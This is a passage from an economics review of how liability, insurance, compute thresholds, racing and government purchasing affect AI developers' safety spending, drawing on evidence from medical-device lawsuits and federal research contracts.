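In the paper by Laufer and colleagues, the companies also bargain, but they agree on how to split revenue before either has invested. If the provider then invests less, the downstream firm pays to fill the gap and the provider's share stays the same. In Tsoy's paper, the agencies negotiate after they know how safe the model is and will pay less for one that needs a lot of extra work, so the provider bears part of the cost of any gap it leaves.

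We can adapt the earlier example to test this. The downstream firm now collects all the revenue, which is 2s, and pays the provider a fixed fee. They agree on the fee after the provider has invested, and the provider gets half of the revenue left after the downstream firm's costs. Without a rule, the provider contributes 0.5 and the downstream firm contributes 1, so safety is 1.5. The provider's profit is 0.75, as before. If the law set a downstream standard of 1.4 and the provider contributed nothing, the downstream firm would earn 2.8 and spend 1.96, leaving 0.84 to divide. The provider would get only 0.42, so it still prefers to contribute 0.5. The same holds for every standard below 1.5. At least in this example, with one downstream firm and squared costs, the timing and form of the fee are enough to remove the backfiring effect.

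The models also differ in what the downstream firm does when there is no rule. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, it adds the same amount of safety no matter how little the provider has done. In Tsoy's model, the downstream agencies have a target level of safety and make up any shortfall left by the provider. A legal standard below that target therefore gives the provider no further assurance.

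Either arrangement could exist in practice. A large customer that tests several models before negotiating a price resembles Tsoy's agencies, while a long contract that gives the provider a fixed percentage of sales is closer to the other model. A developer that charges everyone the same published price fits neither well. Whether a weak downstream rule would do harm may therefore depend on ordinary commercial contracts, which regulators seldom see.

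Tsoy does find a different problem with the provider's incentives. The provider pays the whole cost of its safety work but receives only part of the benefit, because the fee divides the gain between it and the agencies. The agencies would gain collectively by paying for more safety work, but each negotiates alone. Suppose the fee is a fixed subscription, the two sides have equal bargaining power, the agencies also do some safety work, and their safety grows with the square root of the provider's training data. Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider collects a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit. The agencies tend to do more safety work than would maximise that profit, because an agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals.

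Tsoy uses the model to compare audits, fines and subsidies. An audit that holds the provider to a minimum standard makes the provider invest more, but it may not raise total safety, because agencies that are topping up to their target reduce their own work by whatever the provider adds. The audit can still save money, since one provider's work replaces the same work at every agency. An audit of the agencies' products raises total safety if the standard exceeds their target. If either standard is too strict, the agencies may stop using the provider's model or the provider may leave the market.

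Higher fines for accidents raise total safety investment and reduce profits. Subsidies raise both, but they cost public money and can go to the wrong company. When the agencies are adding to the provider's safety investment, a modest subsidy to the provider only replaces their spending, so the subsidy should go to the agencies to raise the total. If the provider already invests so much that the agencies invest nothing, the subsidy should go to the provider. These results assume that auditors measure safety perfectly. Tsoy also considers only smaller, more frequent errors, not catastrophic risks.

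### Damages larger than the company

Liability can fall on either company in the supply chain. Tsoy finds that moving part of an existing liability from the agencies to the provider does not affect safety, because the provider charges higher fees in response. A new liability gives the companies more reason to invest in safety, but it also makes the business less profitable and may shrink it. The result about moving liability assumes that whoever is liable can pay, which would not be true in the largest disasters.

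The standard model of liability has one company and one possible accident. The company spends x on safety, and the probability of the accident, p(x), falls as x rises. It chooses x to make this total as small as possible:

x + p(x) × (the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller)

The second part is the damages the company expects to pay. Using the smaller figure accounts for the judgment-proof problem.

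For example, suppose a company that spends x billion dollars on safety has a probability p(x) = 0.01/(1 + x) of causing the catastrophe. The probability is 1% if it spends nothing and 0.5% if it spends $1 billion. If the most the company could have to pay is L billion dollars, its best choice is x = √(0.01 × L) − 1, or zero if that is negative.

| Most the company could have to pay | Safety spending | Chance of catastrophe |
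|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | 1% |
| $800 billion | $1.8 billion | 0.35% |
| $2 trillion | $3.5 billion | 0.22% |
| $5 trillion | $6.1 billion | 0.14% |

A catastrophe that would do $5 trillion of harm justifies about $6.1 billion of safety spending. A company worth $800 billion spends about $1.8 billion, and one worth $50 billion spends nothing. The larger company's spending still leaves about $17.7 billion of expected harm. Spending another $4.2 billion would reduce that harm by $10.6 billion, but almost all of the benefit would go to other people.

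These figures probably overstate the effect of liability on safety spending. A company's market value would collapse after a catastrophe, so victims could collect much less than $800 billion. They might also fail to prove that the company caused the harm. If they had a one-in-four chance of winning, the company would act as if it could lose $200 billion and would spend about $400 million on safety.

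The calculation so far assumes strict liability. Negligence can work better for a company that cannot pay damages in full. If courts regard $4 billion of safety spending as reasonable care, the company can spend that and owe nothing, or it can spend $1.8 billion and expect to pay $2.8 billion in damages, for a total of about $4.7 billion. It therefore spends the $4 billion. If courts demanded the full $6.1 billion, however, ignoring the standard would cost less, and the company would spend only $1.8 billion on safety.

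Compulsory insurance, which Trout advocates, is meant to make companies account for damages they could not pay themselves. Suppose a company must insure itself against the full $5 trillion before it releases a model, and the insurer charges a premium equal to its expected payout. Safety spending then lowers the premium, and the company minimizes its total cost by spending $6.1 billion on safety. This works only if the insurer can tell how safe the company is. If the premium doesn't depend on safety, a fully insured company has no financial reason to spend anything on it, which is worse than having no insurance.

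Insurers also probably could not pay $5 trillion. If they covered $1.2 trillion beyond the company's own $800 billion, the amount at stake would be $2 trillion and the company would spend $3.5 billion. Insurance that covers less than the company could pay by itself does not increase the amount at stake.

Some legal scholars propose punitive damages for near misses, meaning smaller accidents with the same cause as a possible catastrophe. The company survives a near miss, so a court can make it pay for the risk it took. In the example, the company could not pay $4.2 trillion of the possible harm. If 20 near misses occur for every catastrophe, a court could add $4.2 trillion / 20 = $210 billion to the damages for each near miss. The company would then expect to pay for the full harm and would spend $6.1 billion on safety.

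The scheme fails if near misses are too rare. With only five for each catastrophe, the extra damages would be $840 billion, again more than the company has. The scheme also depends on the same work preventing both small and large accidents. If a cheap filter would stop the near misses without reducing the underlying danger, the company would buy the filter. Very large awards would also give it a strong reason to hide near misses.

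### The cost of crossing a compute threshold

Suppose a compute-based rule imposes the same compliance cost on every model above its threshold. A developer that planned a training run below the threshold can ignore the rule. A developer that planned a larger run can either comply or reduce the run to just below the threshold and sell a weaker model. It will reduce the run only if crossing the threshold is worth less to it than the cost of complying.

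For a developer that planned to go only slightly over, this is quite likely. A developer normally increases a training run until more computing power no longer pays for itself, so a small reduction from that point costs very little. A large reduction costs much more. As an illustration, suppose that reducing a run to a tenth of its planned size costs $200 million in profit, and that the loss grows with the square of the reduction, measured in powers of ten:

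loss = $200 million × (log₁₀ of planned compute divided by the threshold)²

If compliance costs $8 million, developers that planned to use up to about 1.6 times the threshold will stay below it, and those with larger plans will comply. Models would then cluster just under the threshold, with a gap just above it. Economists have found the same pattern among French companies near the size at which extra labour rules begin. If compliance costs $32 million, the gap extends to about 2.5 times the threshold. A developer that planned to use ten times the threshold would lose $200 million by avoiding the rule, so it would comply in both cases.

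An absence of bunching just below a compute limit is weak evidence that a rule costs little to comply with, because the companies with the largest models may find it expensive and comply anyway. Bunching may also be temporary. If planned training runs double in size every year, a developer that shrinks a run to stay just under the limit this year will find it worthwhile to cross next year.

A fixed cost gives the developer little reason to do safety research. Once it crosses the threshold, it pays the same $8 million whether it learns a lot about its model or nothing. It might fund research that makes compliance cheaper, but only if the research costs less than it saves. A developer that stays below the threshold may instead research how to get more capability from the same training compute.

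### Racing to be first

Developers may also neglect safety because they are racing to build a more capable system. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which each company divides its resources between speed and safety. When more companies compete, each puts a larger share into speed. Companies may keep racing even when they expect advanced AI to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part.

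The same model is a reason to be cautious about restricting computing power. When only a few companies are competing, more resources can make the race safer, because each company can do more safety work alongside its capability work. If one company can credibly commit to going more slowly, its rivals may also slow down in response.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares a rule about safety spending with a rule about speed. In its model, three companies race through the period in which AI systems go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. These numbers are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. If every company had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, the chance of catastrophe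 would fall to 53.6%. If a common rule slowed capability research at all three, the period would last 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%.

The difference comes partly from an assumption about diminishing returns. In Gan's formula, five times as much computing power for safety produces only about 1.6 times as much safety knowledge each month, while slower development gives researchers many more months to learn. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit the speed of development. Gan allows that the audits could reduce risk by increasing safety effort, but the companies in the model still race as fast as before.

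*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares two ways a rule could reserve computing power for safety research: taking it from paying customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves the pace of development unchanged, while taking it from capability research also delays more dangerous models. That delay gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better products. Which option involves the smaller sacrifice depends largely on how much of the computing power customers could use once the race was over. Gan's results depend on the same invented scenario, so the comparison is more useful than the exact numbers.

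### Whether the money buys research

Most of these models predict total spending on safety and do not separate research from other work. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, effort is a single quantity, and the model does not specify what it consists of. In the liability example, a company could spend its $6.1 billion on more security staff, filters or scientists, and the formula would treat them all alike.

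A company that wants only to reduce its expected damages will start with whatever reduces them most per dollar. That will often be a method it already knows, because research takes time and may fail. Suppose, in the liability example, that known methods are useful for the first $2 billion of spending and only new methods can reduce the risk further. The company that could lose $800 billion stops at $1.8 billion and does no research. The company that could lose $5 trillion spends $2 billion on known methods and $4.1 billion on research. Insurance or punitive damages would then have a much larger proportional effect on research than on total spending. But if known methods remained useful up to $6.1 billion, neither company would do any research.

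A research discovery can also make later models safer and help other companies, benefits that the liability formula omits. Gan's formal model includes the benefit to later models. In it, safety research builds a stock of knowledge that reduces every later danger, so early work is worth more than late work. However, Gan has to assume how much knowledge a given amount of computing power produces, and he assumes that half of the usual progress would happen with no computing power set aside for safety research. If the true share were higher, a rule reserving computing power for safety would achieve less.

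## Liability and invention in medical devices and other industries

Formal models show how the threat of damages could lead a company to fund safety research, but not whether companies respond that way. The best evidence comes from American medical device makers. Researchers can count both the lawsuits and the inventions in this industry, because patients have brought more than 200,000 claims against the largest companies and a regulator must clear all but the least risky products.

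Much of this research tests the complaint, made by the business scholar Michael Porter in 1990, that American product liability was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation". Economists call this a chilling effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) reviews the reasons to expect one. Lawsuits cost money and distract managers. After an injury, people tend to believe that the company should have foreseen it. In one experiment, judges preferred older products with well-known hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. Such a preference would especially penalise safety research, because its results are new. But lawsuits also make a dangerous old product more expensive to keep on the market, and customers who hear about the lawsuits may pay more for a safer product.

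### Device makers during a lawsuit

Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices in the United States, sorts them into narrow categories such as pulmonary valves. For each company, category and year, Galasso and Luo recorded whether the company applied to the FDA to sell at least one new device. They counted a category as litigated while one federal judge had a large combined case open, covering many patients' claims about the same product. Sixteen of the companies faced such a case, in 28 of 2,089 categories. An open case averaged 913 new claims a year.

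The study compares each company's applications in a litigated category with its applications there in other years, and subtracts the general trend in categories without lawsuits. In years without litigation, the companies applied in these categories 37% of the time. While a case was open, that probability fell by 13 to 16 percentage points, or about 40%, depending on what the analysis controlled for. Applications had not been falling before the lawsuits began.

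| Measure | Change during litigation | Change after litigation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of applying to sell a new device | −16 points | −4 points (could be chance) |
| Probability of filing a safety patent | +3.1 points | +0.3 points (could be chance) |
| Safety's share of patents | +1.7 points | +0.2 points (could be chance) |
| Injuries and deaths as a share of later problem reports | −21 points | −47 points |

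The typical case lasted about seven years, and applications returned to normal from about the second year after it closed. Companies did not start applying again during the longest cases, as they would have if they had only needed time to develop a safer device. Galasso and Luo suggest that many were waiting for the case to end, because a plaintiff's lawyer can sometimes present a redesign as evidence that the original was defective. The legal system may therefore delay safer products, even though it is meant to encourage them.

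The decline was also limited to the litigated category. Other companies in that category applied less often too, by about 6 percentage points. A company sued over one kind of hip implant did not cut back on applications for other kinds. In more distant categories within the same medical specialty, defendants applied slightly more often, perhaps because they moved staff and money there.

The companies did not slow their research and, if anything, filed more patents in the fields that matched the litigated devices. To find safety patents, Galasso and Luo searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safe", "reliable" and "failure", which picked out 6.6% of the companies' device patents. The increase of 1.7 percentage points in the table is large relative to that share, but it disappeared once the case closed. A word search is also a crude measure, because lawyers may change how a company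 being sued describes an invention without changing the invention itself.

The devices introduced during and after litigation seem to have been safer. They later drew fewer reports of problems, and a smaller share of those reports involved injury or death. But it is hard to know how much safer they were without figures on how many patients used each device. Fewer reports could mean fewer users, and the share of serious reports could fall because doctors stopped giving the device to their sickest patients.

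### Whether the lawsuits caused the decline

Bad press, for example, might both attract lawsuits against a product and make its maker lose interest in it. To isolate the effect of the lawsuits, an economist needs an instrument, which is something that changed the number of lawsuits but didn't affect new products in any other way. Galasso and Luo use two changes in regulation.

The FDA normally publishes reports of medical device injuries and malfunctions, and plaintiffs' lawyers search them for cases. From 1999 to 2019, it let makers of about 100 kinds of device submit many of their reports in summaries that it did not publish. It received 5.8 million reports this way before journalists at Kaiser Health News exposed the programme. So two devices could cause the same number of problems while one had a much cleaner public record. Lawsuits followed the public reports, but the hidden reports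 did not make lawsuits more likely.

When Galasso and Luo use only the differences in litigation that came from hidden reports, they again find that lawsuits reduce the number of new products. One weakness is that companies chose whether to use the programme, so a second version of the test relies instead on which companies the FDA had probably told about it in the 1990s. The estimated effect is in the same direction. A harder objection is that public reports may also deter hospitals, in which case hiding them would help a device even if no lawyer read them.

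The other change came in 2008, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that patients could not use state law to challenge the design of a device that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Patients could still bring such claims against makers of devices that had passed a lighter review, which requires only similarity to an existing product. The immunity was incomplete because the ruling seemed to leave room for claims about manufacturing defects, as *Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) discusses. Even so, the litigation rate for strictly reviewed devices fell by 3.1 percentage points relative to risky devices that had passed the lighter review.

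The estimate that Galasso and Luo derive from the ruling implies that applications for the protected devices rose by about 4.4 percentage points on the same comparison. Their method attributes this rise entirely to the lawsuits that the ruling prevented:

4.4 / 3.1 ≈ 1.4

Taken literally, the estimate means that a lawsuit lowers the probability of an application by 140 percentage points, which is impossible. The two estimates from the hidden reports, 110 and 350 points, are impossible too. These tests therefore support the claim that lawsuits reduce new products, but they don't establish the size of the effect. The 40% figure comes from the simpler comparison. The estimates may be too large because the ruling also encouraged companies that would never have been sued but had feared it.

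Before the 2008 ruling, litigation over a strictly reviewed device was associated with a fall of 12 percentage points in new applications. Afterwards, it was not associated with any fall. The claims that survived the ruling were probably more often about faulty manufacture, which a company can fix without a new design.

### When the supplier bears the risk

The strongest evidence that liability chills innovation comes from companies that patients did not sue. Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants in the 1980s. Its implants began to break up inside patients, and it filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Because Vitek could not pay, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied five cents' worth of polymer for each implant. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, report that 1,605 patients and spouses joined 651 lawsuits against DuPont. DuPont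 won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits, and many material producers decided that the implant business was not worth the risk. Galasso and Luo reprint a January 1993 letter in which DuPont told customers that the costs of dealing with implant makers had become "unpredictable and excessive". DuPont stopped selling to makers of all permanent implants, including heart valves and pacemakers. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

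To measure the effect on invention, Galasso and Luo compared implant patents with other medical device patents from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failures themselves might have discouraged inventors in those fields. Before 1990, the two groups followed similar trends. After 1990, a typical narrow class of implant patents had 36% fewer patents a year than if it had kept pace with the other devices, a drop of 0.56 from an expected 1.54. The gap widened each year as more suppliers withdrew.

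American companies' implant patents fell by significantly more than foreign companies' did. Both sold to the same American patients under the same liability law, but foreign companies could buy materials more easily from suppliers outside the United States. The difference suggests that fear of implants among doctors and patients doesn't fully explain the decline. Some inventors may have switched from implants to other devices, which would exaggerate the gap, but Galasso and Luo estimate that this accounts for at most 17% of it. Applications to the FDA for the riskiest class of implants also fell, by about half.

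The legal risk to chemical companies reduced invention by their customers but not by the companies themselves. The companies' patents on polymers used in implants kept pace with other chemical patents, because those polymers had far larger markets elsewhere.

In Tsoy's model, a supplier that takes on more liability charges higher fees, but DuPont could not raise its price enough to cover the liability. It sold very little to implant makers, could not easily tell which of them made safe products, and had no good way to protect itself if another one went bankrupt, so it was simpler to refuse them all.

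In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from liability as long as they took no part in designing or making the implants. Four to five years later, patents on implants recovered relative to patents on other devices. Galasso and Luo offer this as an illustration, since other things also changed over those years. They estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but do not subtract the injuries that some of those devices would have caused.

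Similarly, several vaccine producers left the American market in the 1970s and 1980s. Galasso and Luo think they probably left because vaccines earned too little to justify the legal risk. Congress responded in 1986 by limiting producers' liability and setting up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, to compensate people injured by vaccines.

### Publicity and buyers' demand

In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. The hospital had reconfigured a computed tomography (CT) scanner to get better images of blood flow. The *New York Times* published more than 20 articles about this and other radiation accidents over two years. Galasso and Luo (2021), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, studied how scanner makers responded, and they summarise the results in Brookings' *Risk perception,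 tort liability, and emerging technologies*.

Between 2005–09 and 2010–15, applications for patents on radiation safety rose by more than 100% relative to those for other aspects of the same machines, such as image quality. All the major makers also revived a method of constructing images they had shelved long before. It was slower and produced images that looked unfamiliar to radiologists, but it could cut the dose by up to 80–90% in some uses. Reviving it went well beyond preventing the kind of mistake the hospital had made.

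Liability explains little of this directly. The FDA found that GE Healthcare and Toshiba, which made the scanners involved, had not broken its rules. The courts also cleared them, because the hospitals were mainly responsible for the errors. Companies with no connection to the accidents also changed their research. Surveys showed that doctors had underestimated how much radiation their patients received and became much more aware of it after the accidents. Makers could now expect customers to choose a low dose over a faster scan.

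But the accidents changed more than publicity. Galasso and Luo (2023), in *Managing Medical Device Liability through Innovation*, point out that a safer scanner also protects the hospital from lawsuits, so hospitals wanted safer scanners partly for legal protection. The accidents also alerted makers to possible future lawsuits. The FDA recommended particular fixes and could have imposed rules if the industry had done nothing.

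A safety feature can pay for itself because customers pay more for it or because the company loses less in court. Childproof medicine containers mainly reduce legal losses, since many adults find them hard to open. Surgical robots mainly sell for more because surgeons value their precision, yet Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci robot, was involved in 253 federal product liability cases between 2009 and 2022. Syringes with retractable needles both sell for more and reduce legal losses. Liability should matter most for features like the childproof container, which customers would not pay for. CT scanners are therefore weak evidence about how liability would affect protection against rare AI catastrophes, since that protection does little to win customers.

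### Insurance premiums and doctors' liability

Companies may also respond to the risk of a lawsuit before anyone sues. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, examined large American manufacturers between 1980 and 1984. They found, as Brookings reports, that companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research, unless those costs were exceptionally high. The link was stronger for research on products than on production processes, which makes sense if companies were redesigning products to avoid claims.

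This is a correlation, however, and research could be raising insurance costs rather than the reverse. A company that does a lot of research sells more untested products, so its insurer may charge more.

*Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017), a study of malpractice law with a clearer design, compared American states that limited doctors' liability with states that did not. Medical device patenting fell significantly in the states that limited it, most of all in the fields where doctors were most likely to face a claim. The reforms protected doctors, not device makers, so patenting probably fell because doctors' demand for devices changed. Doctors have less reason to buy a monitor that helps them avoid mistakes when their liability for those mistakes is limited. Because device makers sell nationwide, comparing states captures only the influence of local doctors on nearby inventors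 and may miss much of the national effect.

This result seems to conflict with the one from *Riegel*, where less liability led to more new products. But *Riegel* protected device makers, removing a cost of launching a device. Malpractice reform protected doctors, who then had one less reason to buy safer devices. The studies also measure different stages of invention. A company can patent an idea years before it applies to sell a product.

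### The amount of invention and its direction

The evidence does not show that liability generally reduces the amount of invention. Higher liability was associated with more research spending among manufacturers and more patents in medical devices. Lawsuits against device makers delayed products but did not reduce patents. Invention did fall sharply where a company's legal risk from a product far exceeded its profit from it and the company could leave the market at little cost.

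The evidence on the direction of research is more consistent and shows a shift towards safety, but the size of the shift varies greatly. In the litigated fields, safety's share of patents rose by less than two percentage points and then fell back. Radiation safety patents more than doubled relative to other scanner patents, although the makers owed no damages. These measures are too different to compare exactly, but they suggest that worried customers can redirect research at least as strongly as a lawsuit.

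Safety inventions for implants may have declined less than other implant inventions, but the evidence is only suggestive because the study did not identify safety inventions separately. Patents of every quality, judged by how often later patents cited them, declined, but the decline was smallest in the middle of the range. Galasso and Luo note that their work on malpractice reform had suggested that inventions that reduce legal risk are more common in that middle range.

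Galasso and Luo acknowledge that a shift towards safety may also hold back new technologies with unfamiliar risks, some of which might have turned out safer than existing ones. None of the studies measures this effect. Galasso and Luo also produced most of this evidence, and nearly all of it concerns one industry in one country.

### From medical devices to AI

Lawsuits over medical devices depend on patients knowing that they were harmed. A patient whose hip implant fails can find out who made it, and may learn that thousands of others have the same problem. Someone harmed during conversations with a chatbot may have a similarly clear record. But a job applicant whom a hiring model wrongly rejects may never find out, and a voter who believes a fake video has no obvious loss to claim for. If nobody sues over such harms, liability gives companies little reason to study them.

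In the case of the hidden FDA reports, problems led to lawsuits only when lawyers could read about them. A liability law for AI would therefore probably have more effect if the government also published reports of AI accidents. This is an inference from medical devices, and publishing reports would not help with harms that nobody recognises.

Defects are also easier to prove in a device than in a language model. Engineers can examine a broken implant, whereas a model may give a dangerous answer once and a harmless one the next time. The harm may also depend on the user's intentions or on how another company configured the model. The CT manufacturers escaped liability because hospitals had set up the scanners wrongly, and an AI developer could make the same argument about its customers. Liability might still influence the developer indirectly if those customers demanded safer models, as doctors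 seem to have done with devices.

The FDA reviews the riskier devices before sale, collects reports of problems afterwards and can order recalls. The device studies therefore measure what liability adds to demanding regulation. No American agency approves general AI models before their release, so preventing harm would depend more on liability, and courts would have less information about the models' risks.

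AI companies also release products much faster. A device maker can postpone a new hip implant until a seven-year case ends, but an AI developer that released no models for seven years would probably go out of business, so it would have to keep changing its product during the case. If it feared that a fix would count as evidence against the earlier version, it might avoid studying the flaw closely or writing down what it found. Liability could then discourage safety research while new products continued to appear, the reverse of what happened with devices.

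The evidence is weakest for unprecedented catastrophes. Device makers and courts learned from millions of reports of smaller failures. An AI catastrophe might happen without such reports beforehand, and the damages could far exceed what the developer could pay.

The implant case may be the closest parallel, because AI developers also sell a general-purpose input to many small companies whose products they do not design. Brookings warns that these developers may refuse to supply AI for risky but valuable uses. It also describes a theoretical argument by Hay and Spier (2005) that holding a supplier liable for damages a bankrupt customer cannot pay works well if the supplier can tell safe customers from dangerous ones. DuPont could not do this, but an AI developer that runs its model on its own servers can see much of what customers do with it, so it could charge risky customers more or require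 them to take precautions.

That is less likely where the market is small and the possible damages are large, as they might be for software that gives medical advice. A developer could stop serving those customers and lose very little. Its own research might continue as before, as the polymer companies' did, so counting its safety papers would not measure the loss of safer medical software that its former customers would otherwise have built.

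## Government purchasing and corporate research outside AI safety

DuPont stopped selling material for implants because its sales were too small to justify the legal risk. Government purchasing affects the same tradeoff by increasing sales. Economists, mostly using data on American federal contracts, have studied whether it also leads companies to do research at their own expense.

### How a later sale pays for research

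In April 2020 NASA gave SpaceX, Blue Origin and Dynetics a combined $1 billion to start developing a vehicle to land astronauts on the Moon. A year later, with its budget under pressure, it gave the next contract, worth $2.9 billion, to SpaceX alone. Blue Origin protested unsuccessfully and offered to put up to $2 billion of its own money into the work if it could stay in the competition. *The Role of Government Procurement in American Innovation* (Cioaca, 2025) attributes the offer to the billions of dollars in government orders that the winner could expect afterwards.

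Public money crowds in private research when it leads a company to spend more of its own money on research, and crowds it out when it pays for work the company would have done anyway. A research contract could do either, but the prospect of a later order is one reason to expect crowding in. American law generally requires agencies to hold open competitions, with exceptions, including one for follow-on production of major systems. An agency can therefore hold a competition for the research and give the winner the production order without a second one, which amounts to a guarantee of demand, usually an implicit one. In Cioaca's data, 81% of the companies that won a research contract later received a production contract without competition, compared with 35% of those that never won one.

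A simplified example with invented numbers shows when this arrangement helps. Two companies compete to design a radio, and the government can see which prototype is better but not how hard either company worked on it. One manufacturer could build the radio for $80 million and another for $100 million. In an auction, the cheaper manufacturer wins by bidding just under its rival's cost, so the government pays about $100 million. Suppose the government instead gives the $100 million order to the company with the better prototype, which could build the radio itself for $90 million. That company can tell the cheaper manufacturer to accept $90 million or lose the work, and keep the remaining $10 million.

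The $10 million is an extra prize for good research. The government can keep the prize and get a better prototype, or cut its research payment by $10 million and get the same prototype for less. In the second case, the company pays for more of the research itself, but total research does not rise. A company that cannot manufacture has no bargaining power here and gains nothing from the arrangement.

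### Separating contracts from companies' own plans

In *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D*, Belenzon and Cioaca (2025) matched $4.2 trillion of federal contracts to American listed companies. Cioaca's doctoral thesis includes a detailed version of the same study, which follows 4,520 companies from 1980 to 2015, all with some research spending and at least one patent. Of these, 2,578 received contracts, which made up about a third of all federal contract spending. Government codes separate research contracts from the rest, which the study calls production contracts.

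*Buyers of First Resort* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2022) distinguishes "upstream" research, which produces scientific knowledge, from "downstream" development, which turns it into products. It measures research by the papers that company scientists publish and development by patents. It also uses a biographical directory to count the eminent scientists each company employed. Belenzon and Cioaca acknowledge that some technical advances appear in papers and some science appears in patents, so the distinction is rough.

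Comparing companies that won more contracts with companies that won fewer would be misleading. A breakthrough in sensors might lead the government to buy more sensor research and lead companies to do more of it anyway. The bias could also run the other way if agencies use contracts to support struggling suppliers. Belenzon and Cioaca therefore looked for changes in funding that did not originate with the company:

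- They took the research contracts that went to the rest of a company's broad industry, and divided them among its branches in fixed proportions.
- They took the research budgets of the federal agencies that buy from that industry.
- They took the difference between the budget requested for each agency and the amount Congress approved.

The third is the most convincing. Suppose an agency asks for $10 billion because a technology looks promising, and Congress gives it $11 billion after a political bargain. The request may reflect the state of the technology, but the extra $1 billion probably has more to do with politics. The study uses such windfalls to predict how much research money each company's industry would receive, then looks only at the part of the company's contracts that varies with that prediction. Contractors also lobby Congress, so even a windfall may not be entirely independent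 of their plans.

### How much research the contracts brought

All three methods give nearly the same answer. When a company's research contracts rose by 10%, its own research spending rose by about 0.6%. That sounds small, but the average company spent far more on research than it received in research contracts, $99.9 million a year against $11.6 million. The effect of one more dollar in contracts is therefore:

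0.062 × (99.9 / 11.6) ≈ $0.53

Given the standard error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 13 to 94 cents. Other estimates are similar. Knott (2025), in *Has Corporate Science Really Declined*, cites an older figure of 27 cents from national totals and says that recent studies of individual companies find about twice as much. Companies can later recover some of this spending as overhead on federal contracts, so not all of it is ultimately their own money.

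The effect on papers is less certain. Cioaca estimates that another $10 million in research contracts led to 3% more papers, but the result just misses statistical significance at the 5% level. At that rate, one more paper took $23.3 million in contracts. Most of that money paid for other things, so the figure isn't the price of a discovery, but it does show how little of what a government buys may become public knowledge. The thesis also reports a 12% rise in eminent scientists, but applying the calculation used for spending to the estimate for scientists gives only about 2%, so the larger figure should be treated with caution.

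Patents did not rise, and they fell slightly when weighted by how often later patents cited them. Cioaca's main explanation is that agencies can observe development work more easily and pay for it directly, so companies have no reason to add their own money. But patents could also stay flat while development increased, because a company with an assured government customer may need patents less or may prefer to keep its methods secret.

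The study used the end of the Cold War as a second test. Between 1988 and 1992, the Defense Department's purchases fell by 38%, while the health department's nearly tripled. The reasons were mainly political, and some industries gained research contracts even as total government demand fell. Cioaca selected industries where research contracts jumped by at least 44.8% in a year but total sales changed only moderately. Within them, she compared 111 companies that had held research contracts in the early 1980s with 1,284 that had not. After the jump, the 111 companies published more papers and employed more eminent scientists, but their total research spending did not change. They may have moved money from development to science. If so, the contracts changed the kind of research they did but not how much they spent on it, which does not fit easily with the 53-cent figure.

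### Whether the later sale was the reason

Nobody can observe an implicit promise, so Belenzon and Cioaca checked whether crowding in was strongest where guaranteed demand was most likely. Their theory predicts a larger effect for big companies, which can usually manufacture what they design, and for industries where agencies often award production contracts without competition.

| Companies | Change in papers when research contracts rise by 10% | 95% margin of error |
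|---|---|---|
| All | +0.34% | ±0.35 |
| Above-median sales for their industry | +0.50% | ±0.45 |
| Below-median sales for their industry | −0.03% | ±0.51 |
| Industries with the most production awards without competition | +1.02% | ±1.00 |
| Other industries | +0.37% | ±0.37 |

The pattern matches the prediction, but the margins of error are wide. The differences between large and small companies and between the two groups of industries could each be due to chance.

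A comparison of agencies supports the same conclusion. The Army, Navy and Air Force awarded at least half of their production contracts by value without competition, and their research contracts led companies to publish more. DARPA, the military research agency behind the AI Forge programme, spends about nine-tenths of its contract money on research and awarded almost no production contracts without competition. Its contracts did not lead companies to publish more. DARPA may still have paid for excellent research, but companies do not seem to have added research of their own.

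The extra papers were also of a kind that companies have little commercial reason to produce, because of the appropriability problem. The increase came in papers that rivals' patents cited but the company's own did not, and that patents protected poorly. This is the study's most encouraging result for anyone who wants companies to produce shared knowledge about safety.

### Why the effect weakened

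Belenzon and Cioaca find that crowding in was stronger before the mid-1990s. Congress had been pressing agencies to cut costs and buy more openly, and in 1994 it passed a law directing them to prefer products already on the commercial market. Production contracts awarded without competition fell from 57% of contract spending in 1980 to 34% in 2020, and research contracts fell from 13% to 8%. Companies that did not publish science received 6% of the money in 1980 and 42% in 2015.

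A company that must compete again for the production order has less reason to spend its own money on the research. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly correlational, and companies were also giving up science for other reasons. *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2021) reports that research fell from 31% of American business R&D in 1986 to 20% in 2015, with development making up the rest. Belenzon and Cioaca think purchasing reform may have contributed to this decline.

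The reforms also had good reasons behind them. Awarding production without competition can let a supplier charge too much, and it favours companies that already have factories. A government that wants to restore the research incentive would have to accept some of these drawbacks.

### Who profits from innovating for the government

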